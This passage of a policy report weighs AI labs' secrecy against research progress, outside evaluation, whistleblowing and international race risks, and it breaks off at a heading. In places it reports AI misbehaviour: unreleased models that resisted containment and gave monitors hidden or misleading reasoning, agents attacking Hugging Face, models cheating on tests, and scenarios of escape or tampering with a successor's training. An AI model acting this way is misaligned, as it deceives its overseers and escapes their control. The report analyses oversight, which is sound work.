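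The other discovery was a way of breaking codes called *differential cryptanalysis*. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks for patterns in how the encrypted versions differ. Enough pairs can reveal the key. Researchers at IBM found the method by 1974, while designing DES, a cipher that became the American standard. The National Security Agency (NSA) already knew the method and asked IBM to keep it quiet, because it worked against many other ciphers. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir discovered it independently and published it in 1990, at least 16 years after IBM found it. They found that DES resisted the attack surprisingly well, and in 1994 IBM's Don Coppersmith explained that its designers had intended it to.

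The DES cipher was published in full and sold worldwide, but no outsider could tell why its designers had chosen its tables of numbers. A developer can therefore sell a product while keeping the reasoning behind its design secret. However, very few people outside government studied ciphers in 1974, while thousands of researchers now study language models, many of them at direct competitors.

### The 1970 task force on secrecy

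In the year of Ellis's discovery, a Pentagon advisory panel led by the physicist Frederick Seitz, with Edward Teller as a member, tried to estimate how long technical secrets last (Defense Science Board, 1970). The panel guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, but advised the Pentagon not to count on more than one year for anything vital. It didn't distinguish between theft and independent discovery, since either could end a lead. In the panel's view, the most important discoveries, such as the fact that an atomic bomb works, had never stayed secret.

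The task force also thought officials gave too little weight to the harm secrecy does. Secrecy kept useful results from other American researchers, and sometimes hid information from allies better than from enemies. The laboratories with the most secret work were finding it harder to recruit the best scientists, and one member predicted that American weapons research would be little better than mediocre after another decade of this. As evidence for openness, the report cites the American lead in microwave electronics and computers, which grew after the government released its wartime research in 1946.

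These judgements come from scientists, who tend to favour openness, and computing might have flourished after 1946 anyway. The numbers are acknowledged guesses. GCHQ's lead roughly fits them, but differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for at least three times as long as the average.

The task force's practical advice has held up better. It recommended leaving basic research open and protecting detailed designs and manufacturing techniques, which could cut the amount of secret technical information by as much as 90 percent and make the remaining rules easier to enforce. American stealth developed in roughly this way, with secret aircraft based on openly published theory. AI companies would find it harder to separate research from design, because a research idea can go into a commercial model within months and the code for an experiment may reveal most of how to build the model. The Defense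 Science Board also warned that any lead from secrecy would be temporary "unless each advance is followed by another".

### What the long leads have in common

The table counts each lead from the leader's first success to the follower's, using the same kind of event where possible.

| Case | Dates | Length of lead | What ended it | What mainly sustained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-29 bomber | 1942 to 1947 | Under 5 years | Soviet copy of captured aircraft | Industrial effort |
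| Nene jet engine | 1944 to 1948 | About 4 years | British sale | Engineering skill |
| Quiet submarines | Early 1960s to mid-1980s | Over 20 years | Spying, imported machines and Soviet engineering | Precision manufacturing; Soviet ignorance of the problem |
| First stealth aircraft | 1981 to 2010 | 29 years | Russian and Chinese development | Manufacturing skill, software and weak rivals |
| F-22 fighter | 2005 to 2017 | 12 years, to a less stealthy aircraft | Chinese development, with stolen data | Engines, software and manufacturing skill |
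| Public-key idea | 1970 to 1976 | 6 years | Independent discovery | Secrecy and few outside researchers |
| Cocks's public-key method | 1973 to 1977 | Between 3 and 4 years | Independent discovery | Secrecy and few outside researchers |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier to 1990 | At least 16 years | Independent discovery | Secrecy and few outside researchers |

In the aircraft and submarine cases, the longest leads depended on things a rival had to build for itself. Chips and the factories that make them are a strong equivalent in AI. The American advantage in computing power doesn't depend on keeping algorithms secret, but chip smuggling threatens it much as the Toshiba sale threatened the lead in submarines.

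Tacit skill is a weaker protection in AI. Engineers who train large models do learn things they never write down, such as which early signs mean that a run will fail. But much of the training recipe is code, which works the same for a thief as for its owner. Chinese engineers with the F-22's designs still had to build the aircraft, whereas stolen weights are already the finished product.

The code-making secrets lasted because few people knew them and even fewer outsiders were looking for them. AI companies have neither advantage, because their staff often move to competitors that are working on the same problems. The companies also reveal a lot by selling their models. A company that kept an automated researcher for its own use would be more like the NSA in 1974, with a powerful method and no customers who could reveal it, but its competitors would still be trying to build the same thing.

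The lead times in the table don't translate directly to AI. A new fighter takes about 20 years to develop, so the F-22's 12-year lead was a little over half of one development cycle. If a new AI model takes six months to develop, a proportional lead would be three to four months.

These cases are also a biased sample. Historians write about secrets that came out, especially through a spy or a captured bomber, and much less about small advantages that a rival matched within a year. Leaving those out makes the typical lead look too long. The sample also omits secrets that are still hidden, which makes the typical lead look too short. Until GCHQ disclosed its earlier work in 1997, a historian would have listed public-key cryptography as an American discovery of 1976, with no British lead.

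## What secrecy costs research

Stopping leaks would probably slow a developer's own research, because most rules that keep a method from a rival also keep it from some of the developer's own staff. The illustrative model of the lead assumed no such slowdown.

### Slower work inside the company

Suppose an engineer wants to test a new way of training a model. With light security, she can download a free software package, ask another team what it has tried, let an AI assistant write the code and start the run that afternoon. At the higher security levels, each of these steps needs approval or is forbidden.

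RAND's highest security level for model weights permits only software that the developer wrote itself or got from an extremely reliable source. Researchers at a frontier company use very many software packages, many of them maintained by a single volunteer. The company can write replacements, but an in-house tool has far fewer users to find its bugs than a popular public one, so it may be easier to hack at first.

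At SL4 and above, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rule out AI coding assistants that run outside the company. An AI developer can run its own model inside the isolated network, so it loses less than another business would. But it has had the least time to test its newest model, and if it restricts what that model can do inside the network, researchers lose their best assistant.

Compartments also slow research. At SL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most secret groups, but AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Someone working on training data could spend a month on a problem that another group has already solved. Other security measures cause small interruptions, such as when monitoring software locks a workspace by mistake and its owner has to wait for the security team.

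Vetting and secrecy also reduce the number of people a company can hire. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission had trouble hiring because many scientists expected that all their work there would be classified and that they could publish little of it, according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a guide to the American system. AI companies also employ many researchers from China, who might not pass a government-style check. If those researchers went home, their work would benefit the follower instead of the leader.

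AI may eventually reduce the harm secrecy does to research. In Dean's scenario, the leading company cuts the group that knows its latest methods to about 100 people by the end of 2027. It can do this partly because AI systems do much of the research by then. A company that restricted access earlier would have to manage with fewer human researchers and without AI systems to replace them.

### What classified laboratories have measured

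Figures for how much secrecy slows research are hard to find. One of the few measured examples comes from Los Alamos, which suspended operations in July 2004 after a report that two classified computer disks were missing. Investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed. Thousands of employees stopped their normal work to search for them and take security training. Many returned to their usual jobs after a month, but the suspension lasted seven months.

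The security shutdown at Los Alamos cost $119 million by the laboratory's estimate and up to $367 million by the government's, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Government Denies $14M Costs for Los Alamos Security Shutdown* (2005). SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* explains that the government's figure was an upper limit on the value of lost or delayed work. Secrecy doesn't account for the whole cost, because GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, says the director was also responding to safety concerns. The figures also cover a single security scare, whereas an AI company would want to know what strict rules cost on an ordinary day.

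Quist reports that classification cost the US government and industry about $5.2 billion in the 2000 financial year. This figure covers running the system, but not the discoveries it delayed. His evidence for those delays is mostly testimony. A 1946 report on wartime science concluded that secrecy had "merely slowed down our own production and decreased our time advantage", because enemy scientists often found the same techniques themselves. A manager at a nuclear weapons laboratory saw far more progress in unclassified fields than in classified ones, but many more people also work in unclassified fields.

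The Defense Science Board adds that research on peaceful nuclear reactors sped up remarkably after the government declassified it in the mid-1950s. Countries were also building their first nuclear power stations around then, which would have brought in people and money anyway. All this testimony makes a real slowdown from secrecy likely, but it includes no figure for how much secrecy would slow an AI company.

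### How a slowdown reduces the months gained

Without a measured figure, Aschenbrenner's 10 percent is a reasonable one to try. In the main example of the illustrative model, the follower is six months behind and gets 30 percent of its progress from leaks. From that starting point:

first month's growth in the lead = share of leaks stopped × derived share − leader's slowdown

If the leader's research doesn't slow, stopping every leak adds 0.3 months to the lead each month, or 3.6 months over a year. A 10 percent slowdown subtracts 0.1 months each month, which cuts the year's gain by a third, to 2.4 months. If security stops only half the leaks, the same slowdown cancels about two-thirds of the gain.

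| Slowdown of the leader's research | Lead after a year, all leaks stopped | Lead after a year, half the leaks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 months | 7.6 months |
| 5% | 9.0 months | 7.0 months |
| 10% | 8.4 months | 6.5 months |
| 20% | 7.2 months | 5.5 months |

If secrecy slows the leader by 20 percent and stops half the leaks, the leader ends the year with a shorter lead than it had at the start. Secrecy also helps the leader less if the follower depends less on leaks. When leaks supply only 20 percent of the follower's progress, stopping half of them gains the leader nothing if doing so slows its own progress by 10 percent.

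Some measures hardly affect researchers. Banning a distiller's accounts, for example, inconveniences customers but doesn't disrupt the company's own experiments. A company should therefore weigh each measure's drawbacks against the leaks it stops.

The order in which a company introduces security measures also affects its lead. If restrictions slowed researchers by 10 percent for a year before stopping any leaks, a 6-month lead would shrink to 5.1 months. *Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a post addressed to chief information security officers, recommends preparing for an isolated network by starting with steps that barely affect developers. For example, a company could install the extra cables without using them yet, or record which websites its employees need.

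### Why safety research can lose more

No settled theory predicts how a very capable AI model will behave, so much safety research consists of experiments on the strongest model available. Researchers try to make it misbehave, retrain it and try again, or test whether a weaker model can catch it cheating. This requires wide access to the model that the security team most wants to restrict. Capability researchers need that model too, but they can do a lot by training smaller models and comparing scores, which takes only a few characters of output per model.

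Interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a model, produces much more data. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token, a full record is two megabytes per token. At 100 kilobytes a second, the limit used earlier for a secure enclave, exporting the record of a 1,000-token text would take five and a half hours. The security team might forbid the export anyway, because such records can reveal information about the weights. Researchers could do the whole analysis inside the enclave, but then all their tools and collaborators would have to be inside as well.

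Secrecy also makes safety results harder to replicate. A university group that doubts a company's finding about deception needs the model, and perhaps the training recipe, to repeat the experiment. Outsiders can check capability claims more easily, since customers soon find out whether a new model writes better code. Errors last longer when few qualified people can review a result, as Quist points out about classified science.

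But strong security doesn't harm all safety work. Researchers can still experiment on small open-weight models, and anyone studying whether a model would try to escape needs an isolated network anyway.

### What companies have stopped publishing

For about a decade, technology companies hired academics by offering higher pay and the freedom to publish, and universities built on the results. By February 2024, the top AI companies were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* traces this change to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

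OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, number of weights, amount of data or length of training for several of their largest systems, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Stanford's yearly transparency index (2025) found the whole industry opaque about training data and compute, though many of the areas it examined had been opaque for three years.

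The number of papers from industry has not fallen. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) counted AI preprints, which are papers posted online before formal review. Those written entirely by company staff rose from 822 in 2022 to 1,902 in 2024, and from 5.6 to 5.8 percent of the total. Papers that companies wrote with universities doubled in number but fell from 22 to 19 percent of the total. These counts combine OpenAI with thousands of smaller firms, and about 30 percent of the papers had authors with unidentified employers. A company can also publish many papers without explaining how it trained its best model.

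Secrecy does the most harm to people who can't afford to repeat the unpublished work. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper helped groups with small budgets spend them well, and few universities could have paid for the training runs behind it. The Information (2026) reported that in June 2026 Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, was urging academics to publish more open research in response to the frontier companies' secrecy.

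This matters more to the leader the longer the secrecy lasts. According to Quist, a committee advising in 1945 on which Manhattan Project research to release thought secrecy was probably justified if war was likely within five or ten years, but expected it to weaken the country "disastrously" after perhaps 20 years. Someone who expects AI to automate AI research by 2028 could accept the long-term damage to science for the same reason, but the argument is much weaker for someone who expects this in 2045.

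### Whether open exchange speeds up Chinese companies

The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng thinks American secrecy is already helping China. In *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race* (2025), he writes that knowledge spreads slowly among American companies, which learn each other's methods by hiring each other's staff for huge sums. Ideas spread quickly in China, he says, because companies release their models openly and poach each other's employees. He believes this gives China a path to overtake the United States.

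Part of this argument is clearly right. Z.ai saved itself work by adopting DeepSeek's more efficient form of attention, and no security measure at a California lab could have prevented that. In the illustrative model, such sharing raises the follower's own rate of progress, while secrecy between OpenAI and Anthropic lowers the leader's. By Stanford HAI's count, China produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021.

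The lag that Epoch AI measured for open-weight models grew slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, so openness has not yet let Chinese companies close the gap. Openness may be one reason they keep pace with perhaps a ninth of the compute that American companies have. Distillation and smuggled chips are other reasons, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

Openness also helps competitors abroad. After a conference with Soviet scientists in 1955, the physicists Frederick Seitz and Eugene Wigner warned that a country would struggle to stay ahead if its rival learned all its discoveries and revealed none. Today American companies can read Chinese companies' papers while publishing less themselves. Dean thinks Chinese companies share because they are behind and have little to lose, and expects them to stop once they catch up. If that is why they share, the leader would not necessarily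 speed up by copying their openness.

### Sharing safety findings and withholding methods

A company could limit the harm secrecy does to research by publishing its safety findings while keeping its capability methods secret. This works well for some results. If a model cheats on its tests, the company can describe the cheating and how it noticed, and leave out how it trained the model. Competitors then know what to look for but learn little about building a stronger model.

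Other techniques improve safety and capability together. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. The model becomes less likely to explain how to build a bomb and more useful to paying customers. Publishing such a method would make rivals' models safer but also more competitive. Similarly, showing a model's reasoning lets outsiders check how it reached an answer, but also gives rivals the most useful material for distillation. Even a test of whether a model can do AI research could help rivals, who could train their own models on the same tasks.

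Someone has to judge which effect is larger, and a company judging its own methods has a commercial reason to decide that the valuable ones are too dangerous to share.

Tiered access would let developers show the details to some outsiders without publishing them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers for releasing model weights, with more openness only where there is good evidence of safety. For closed models, *Take SCIFs, it’s dangerous to go alone* suggests secure rooms in universities and AI hubs, where auditors would have full access but could take almost no data out. A university group could use such a room to repeat a safety experiment.

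Each room would need a copy of the weights or a connection to them, which conflicts with the isolation SL5 requires. At that level, researchers would probably have to travel to the model. Secure rooms also protect weights better than they protect methods, because a visitor can remember a training recipe.

For methods that serve both purposes, a time limit may work better. The Defense Science Board wanted every secret document to have an automatic release date, usually one to five years away, with extensions only for clear reasons. In the known AI cases, followers matched important methods about four to nine months after the product appeared. A company that published each method nine months after launch would give its main rivals little they didn't already have, while giving universities the details. But if the method also made models safer, other developers might have spent those nine months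 selling models without it.

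## What secrecy costs outside scrutiny

A longer lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses the time well. Suppose a company says it is spending a six-month lead on fixing a dangerous model. To check this, outsiders need to know:

- which models the company has, including any it trained during those six months
- what each model can do
- what has gone wrong, such as a model escaping from a test
- how many people and chips are working on safety, and how many on the next model

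Measures that protect a developer's lead also hide information that outsiders need to scrutinize its work. If a developer keeps its weights in a sealed enclave, outside researchers can study the model's internal calculations only by working inside the enclave. Secret training methods make it hard to tell whether the company accidentally rewarded a model for cheating. Companies also keep quiet about how they divide their compute, because competitors could learn from the figures. When a company conceals a model's reasoning to prevent distillation, testers can't check that reasoning for signs of deception.

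Outsiders can still learn a lot about a model that a company sells, since any customer can test it, but they can't test a model the company keeps for itself.

### Models that stay inside the company

Internal use protects a lead best, but it is also the hardest case for scrutiny, because outsiders may not know that the model exists.

A model can do harm before its release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), a misaligned model might run itself inside the company without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model shortly before release. Apollo, which tests models for deception, says such testing could not have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was seeking work as an evaluator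 inside AI companies when it wrote this, but its argument doesn't depend on who does the testing.

On 24 November 2026, Axios published the fullest account so far of Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. In internal tests, the models were difficult or impossible to contain. Some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

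OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make the model safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even when this costs it money. It noted that it had delayed training a recent model to allow time for more security.

The public can confirm only part of this account. Unreleased models have proved the Riemann hypothesis and solved hundreds of other mathematics problems, so they are clearly very capable. The statements about containment come from anonymous sources, and readers can't tell how many tests failed or how badly. A government would need that information to decide whether to step in.

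### Concentrated power and late responses

A company with a secret model could have abilities that nobody else can match or defend against. It might, for example, find flaws in every bank's software or run a persuasion campaign that no one recognises as the work of AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that exclusive access to very capable AI could help a small group seize power, because the group would no longer need the cooperation of many people. AI systems that replaced soldiers and civil servants might follow orders that those people would have refused.

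Competition currently limits this danger. Anthropic and OpenAI are probably only weeks apart, so neither keeps an exclusive ability for long. If one got a year ahead, that check would disappear, so lengthening a company's lead makes the problem worse. Outsiders might not notice, because they estimate the gap from public models. Releasing everything isn't a good answer, since criminals would get the same abilities. Some of Axios's sources favoured keeping the models internal and selling products built on them, which would spread the benefits but leave the companies in control.

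Secrecy also delays government responses. Suppose a company uses a model privately for six months before anyone outside learns of it, and a government then needs a year to pass a law. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. At that rate, in the 18 months before the law passed, the company would make as much progress as it used to make in about three years.

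A company can shorten this delay by briefing officials in private, as OpenAI did before it released o1. But the company chooses what those officials hear, and voters and most legislators still know nothing.

### Evaluators who work inside the companies

The main reply is that the public doesn't have to see everything if trustworthy outsiders can. METR has shown that such access is practical. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning.

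In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to a more permanent arrangement in which a team of outsiders has access like an employee's. Their job is to check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains models. The company announced the first team on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, which get less access and more limited rights to publish.

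OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee level" access. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with an agreed subject to assess. They may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, but only as far as their assessment requires.

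| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Safety practices, incidents and training | Six people with employee-like access |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their controls, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a further test of its monitoring is planned | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
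| Transluce, at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The model's internal calculations during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

The details about OpenAI come from the company, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise and that Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

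OpenAI can ask Apollo to delay publication. It can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with staff, such as an engineer's statement that a monitor had been off for a week, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

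### What METR had to leave out

METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic is the best test so far of how such access works. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on it for 11 weeks. METR, which took no payment, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on compute, staffing and AI use. It was quite uncertain about its estimate of a twofold speed-up, and said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3.

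For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. That may well be true, since a record of which kinds of AI assistance make research faster would be valuable to Moonshot. The facts that would show the public how close Anthropic is to automating its research would also help a rival automate its own.

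METR's access exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators. Without METR, readers would not have known that the estimate was so close to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

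Elected officials have had less success. On 4 December, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, wrote to Anthropic after it declined to give him the full METR report. Byrne (2026) points out in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that a worry about publishing commercial secrets is no reason to refuse a confidential copy. He asked for one by 11 December. A parliamentary committee does not compete with Anthropic, though a spy could steal any extra copy.

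Even a good evaluator may not be able to settle how risky a model is for everyone else. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that auditing works when there are agreed standards, and that there is no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Researchers need to see the evidence and debate it before they can agree on such standards. METR's experience supports her argument, because both its staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted material. If experts with full access disagree, the public has to choose which of them to believe.

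### Bank examiners and secret government programmes

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic can also withdraw any authority METR has. Bank supervisors can have a bank fined or ordered to change its practices, and the bank can't remove them. In November, Amodei proposed that the law require embedded evaluators. That would make it harder for a company to end the arrangement, but the law would also have to specify what happens when an evaluator finds something dangerous.

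Bank examiners have failed even with those powers. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors were slow to see how serious the problems were and did not act forcefully enough once they did. Such warnings are confidential, so depositors and investors could not pressure the bank themselves.

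Oversight of secret government programmes has a similar weakness. After a classified briefing on a surveillance programme in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney that he could not evaluate it, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and was not allowed to consult anyone who was. Senator Ron Wyden knew that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2011 he warned that people would be angry when they learned how the government interpreted the law, but he couldn't tell them what it was doing. The public found out only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, an agency contractor, leaked documents. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the bulk collection went beyond what Congress had authorised.

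Overseers with security clearances can do better if they have enough staff and time. Senate investigators read more than six million pages of records on the CIA's prisoner interrogation programme and concluded that the agency had repeatedly misled Congress. They published a summary in 2014, more than five years after the programme ended. AI evaluators would have to work much faster to affect how a company uses a six-month lead.

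Unlike Wyden, METR can publish its conclusions and say which of them depend on redacted evidence. It also has technical experts, whom Rockefeller lacked. But it has less power than either senator had, because they could vote on the law.

### Whistleblowers and incident reports

When evaluators miss something, the public depends on employees to speak up, and strict secrecy makes that harder. Software that detects staff copying secrets will also detect someone gathering evidence for a regulator. If a company tightly restricts what teams can share with each other, an engineer may see one worrying test result without knowing that three other teams have seen the same thing.

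OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff around the start of October 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. Another, Jasmine Wang, said the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email, using access it had given her for recruiting. OpenAI told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of violations, and did not link the firings to METR or the attack.

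Outsiders can't judge who is right, because OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons. The three wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and worried that the company might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR. OpenAI named METR among its evaluators in November, so it did not end that work. But an employee who read about the firings would still have reason to hesitate before answering an evaluator's question. OpenAI had also fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. By his account, he had shared a safety and security document with three outside researchers for comment.

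Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person may reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. But an AI company can do something very dangerous without breaking any law. Even then, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they warn the state's attorney general or federal authorities of a specific and substantial danger. Neither law mentions disclosures to private evaluators such as METR.

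The California law also requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which gives officials some information about unreleased models. But the state can withhold these reports from the public, and the definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack hurt no one, so OpenAI might have had no duty to report it under this law.

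Lawmakers could require companies to report any theft of model weights or escape by a model, even if no one is hurt, and to let employees speak freely to evaluators as well as officials. A confidential report of an escape doesn't need to explain how the model was trained. Giving six evaluators access to a company's methods is riskier, but many more employees already have that access.

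## How protection affects rivals and the chance of agreement

Foreign governments have to guess what a secretive AI company is doing, and they will plan around their guesses. If stronger security at OpenAI leads China to race harder, China could erase some of the months of lead gained by stopping leaks. But the added months become more useful for safety if security lets American companies slow down without fear of theft.

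### Whether security speeds up a race

One argument against protecting model weights is that protection makes winning more valuable. Suppose two countries are competing to build a model that can do almost all AI research. If the loser can steal the winner's model within a month, coming second does little harm. But if the loser has to spend 18 months building its own, the winner has exclusive use until then, so both countries have more reason to hurry. Some people add that companies will invest less in a model that rivals can copy at once.

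The opposite argument is that a leader who fears theft can't risk slowing down. AI safety researchers debating weight security online have given the example of a leader whose model automates 90 percent of AI research. At full speed, the leader could reach superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything, in eight months. A follower with the same model but a fifth of the compute would probably need about 40 months, but the leader can't rule out that it would take only five months.

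If the follower has stolen the model, a cautious leader has to plan for the follower reaching superintelligence in five months, and will probably go at full speed. Without the theft, the follower would need at least 12 more months to build such a model, so the leader would have at least 17 months. If progress is proportional to compute, the leader could then use half its compute for safety work, reach superintelligence in 16 months and still be first.

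The first argument assumes that the rival feels less pressure to race because it expects to be able to steal the winner's model. The second assumes that the rival would use a stolen model to race, and that the leader would use the extra time for safety. That last assumption is doubtful, because the United States made little such use of the time its atomic monopoly gave it.

Companies' current behavior is some evidence against the first argument. They invest enormous sums in developing models even though their security is still well short of SL5, presumably because they can earn money from a model before anyone copies it. Governments may think differently, since they would want a model for power rather than sales.

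The effect of security also depends on its timing. If China steals an automated researcher and the US government then locks down the company that built it, both countries have the same model and neither can see what the other builds next. If the security had been in place before the theft, the United States would have kept a lead it could use.

### How secrecy feeds worst-case guesses

Security that stops a rival's spies from copying a model can also stop the rival from learning how good the model is, and a government that doesn't know may assume the worst. Suppose the United States and China are level, but each thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the other is far ahead. If falling far behind would be disastrous, both will speed up. Each then sees the other building data centres, becomes more worried and builds more of its own.

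This happened with nuclear missiles. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a supposed "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. As president he enlarged the American missile programme before satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had very few long-range missiles.

A country that steals a rival's AI model to inspect it can also use it, whereas a satellite can photograph a missile without giving anyone the missile. This is an objection to the view, held by some people, that the race would be calmer if the major powers could get hold of each other's models. A safer option is to let the rival send questions to the model, but the rival would then have to trust that the company had provided its strongest model and had not weakened it for the occasion.

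Foreign governments may also treat a company's work as evidence about its country. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes how Chinese military researchers drew conclusions about the United States from AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, although DeepMind is based in London. Americans can misjudge China too. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it is trying to build superintelligence first, and some Americans may be deliberately exaggerating the threat. China's public behaviour is limited evidence, though, because it would look the same if China had a secret programme.

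### The threat of sabotage

A rival that fears losing could attack the leader's project instead of trying to overtake it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage could escalate from hidden cyberattacks that spoil a training run to bombing data centres.

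A rival has a motive to sabotage the leader's AI project whether it succeeds or fails. If the leader loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it could dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't, which suggests that a government can strongly fear a rival's project and still not attack it. China would have even more reason to be cautious about bombing an American data centre, because the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Covert cyberattacks seem more plausible than bombing.

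The network isolation that SL5 requires would make spying and cyberattacks harder. A frightened rival would know less about the project and have fewer ways to interfere short of physical force. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend more transparency about data centres, clear warnings about what would provoke an attack, and building data centres far from cities. They also want developers to protect model weights, but mainly from terrorists and small hostile states. It is hard to build a system that keeps terrorists out while showing China enough to reassure it.

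*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a hypothetical crisis caused by successful security. An American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, and no other country manages to steal it. The United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips, and China threatens war if American development continues. To avoid war, the two countries agree to let China verify that American development is moving slowly. China has too few chips to need much monitoring itself, and it might also receive older American models or a share of the economic gains. The scenario shows how a large, well-protected lead could result in the leading country having to accept inspections.

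In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, argue that an American national project to gain a unilateral lead could provoke a war with countries that refuse to be dominated. They also think that the rush to stay ahead would make losing control of the AI more likely, and that if the project succeeded, whoever ran it could hold on to power indefinitely. Better security doesn't remove any of these risks, and by making the lead larger it could increase the risks of war and of indefinite rule.

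### How China has responded

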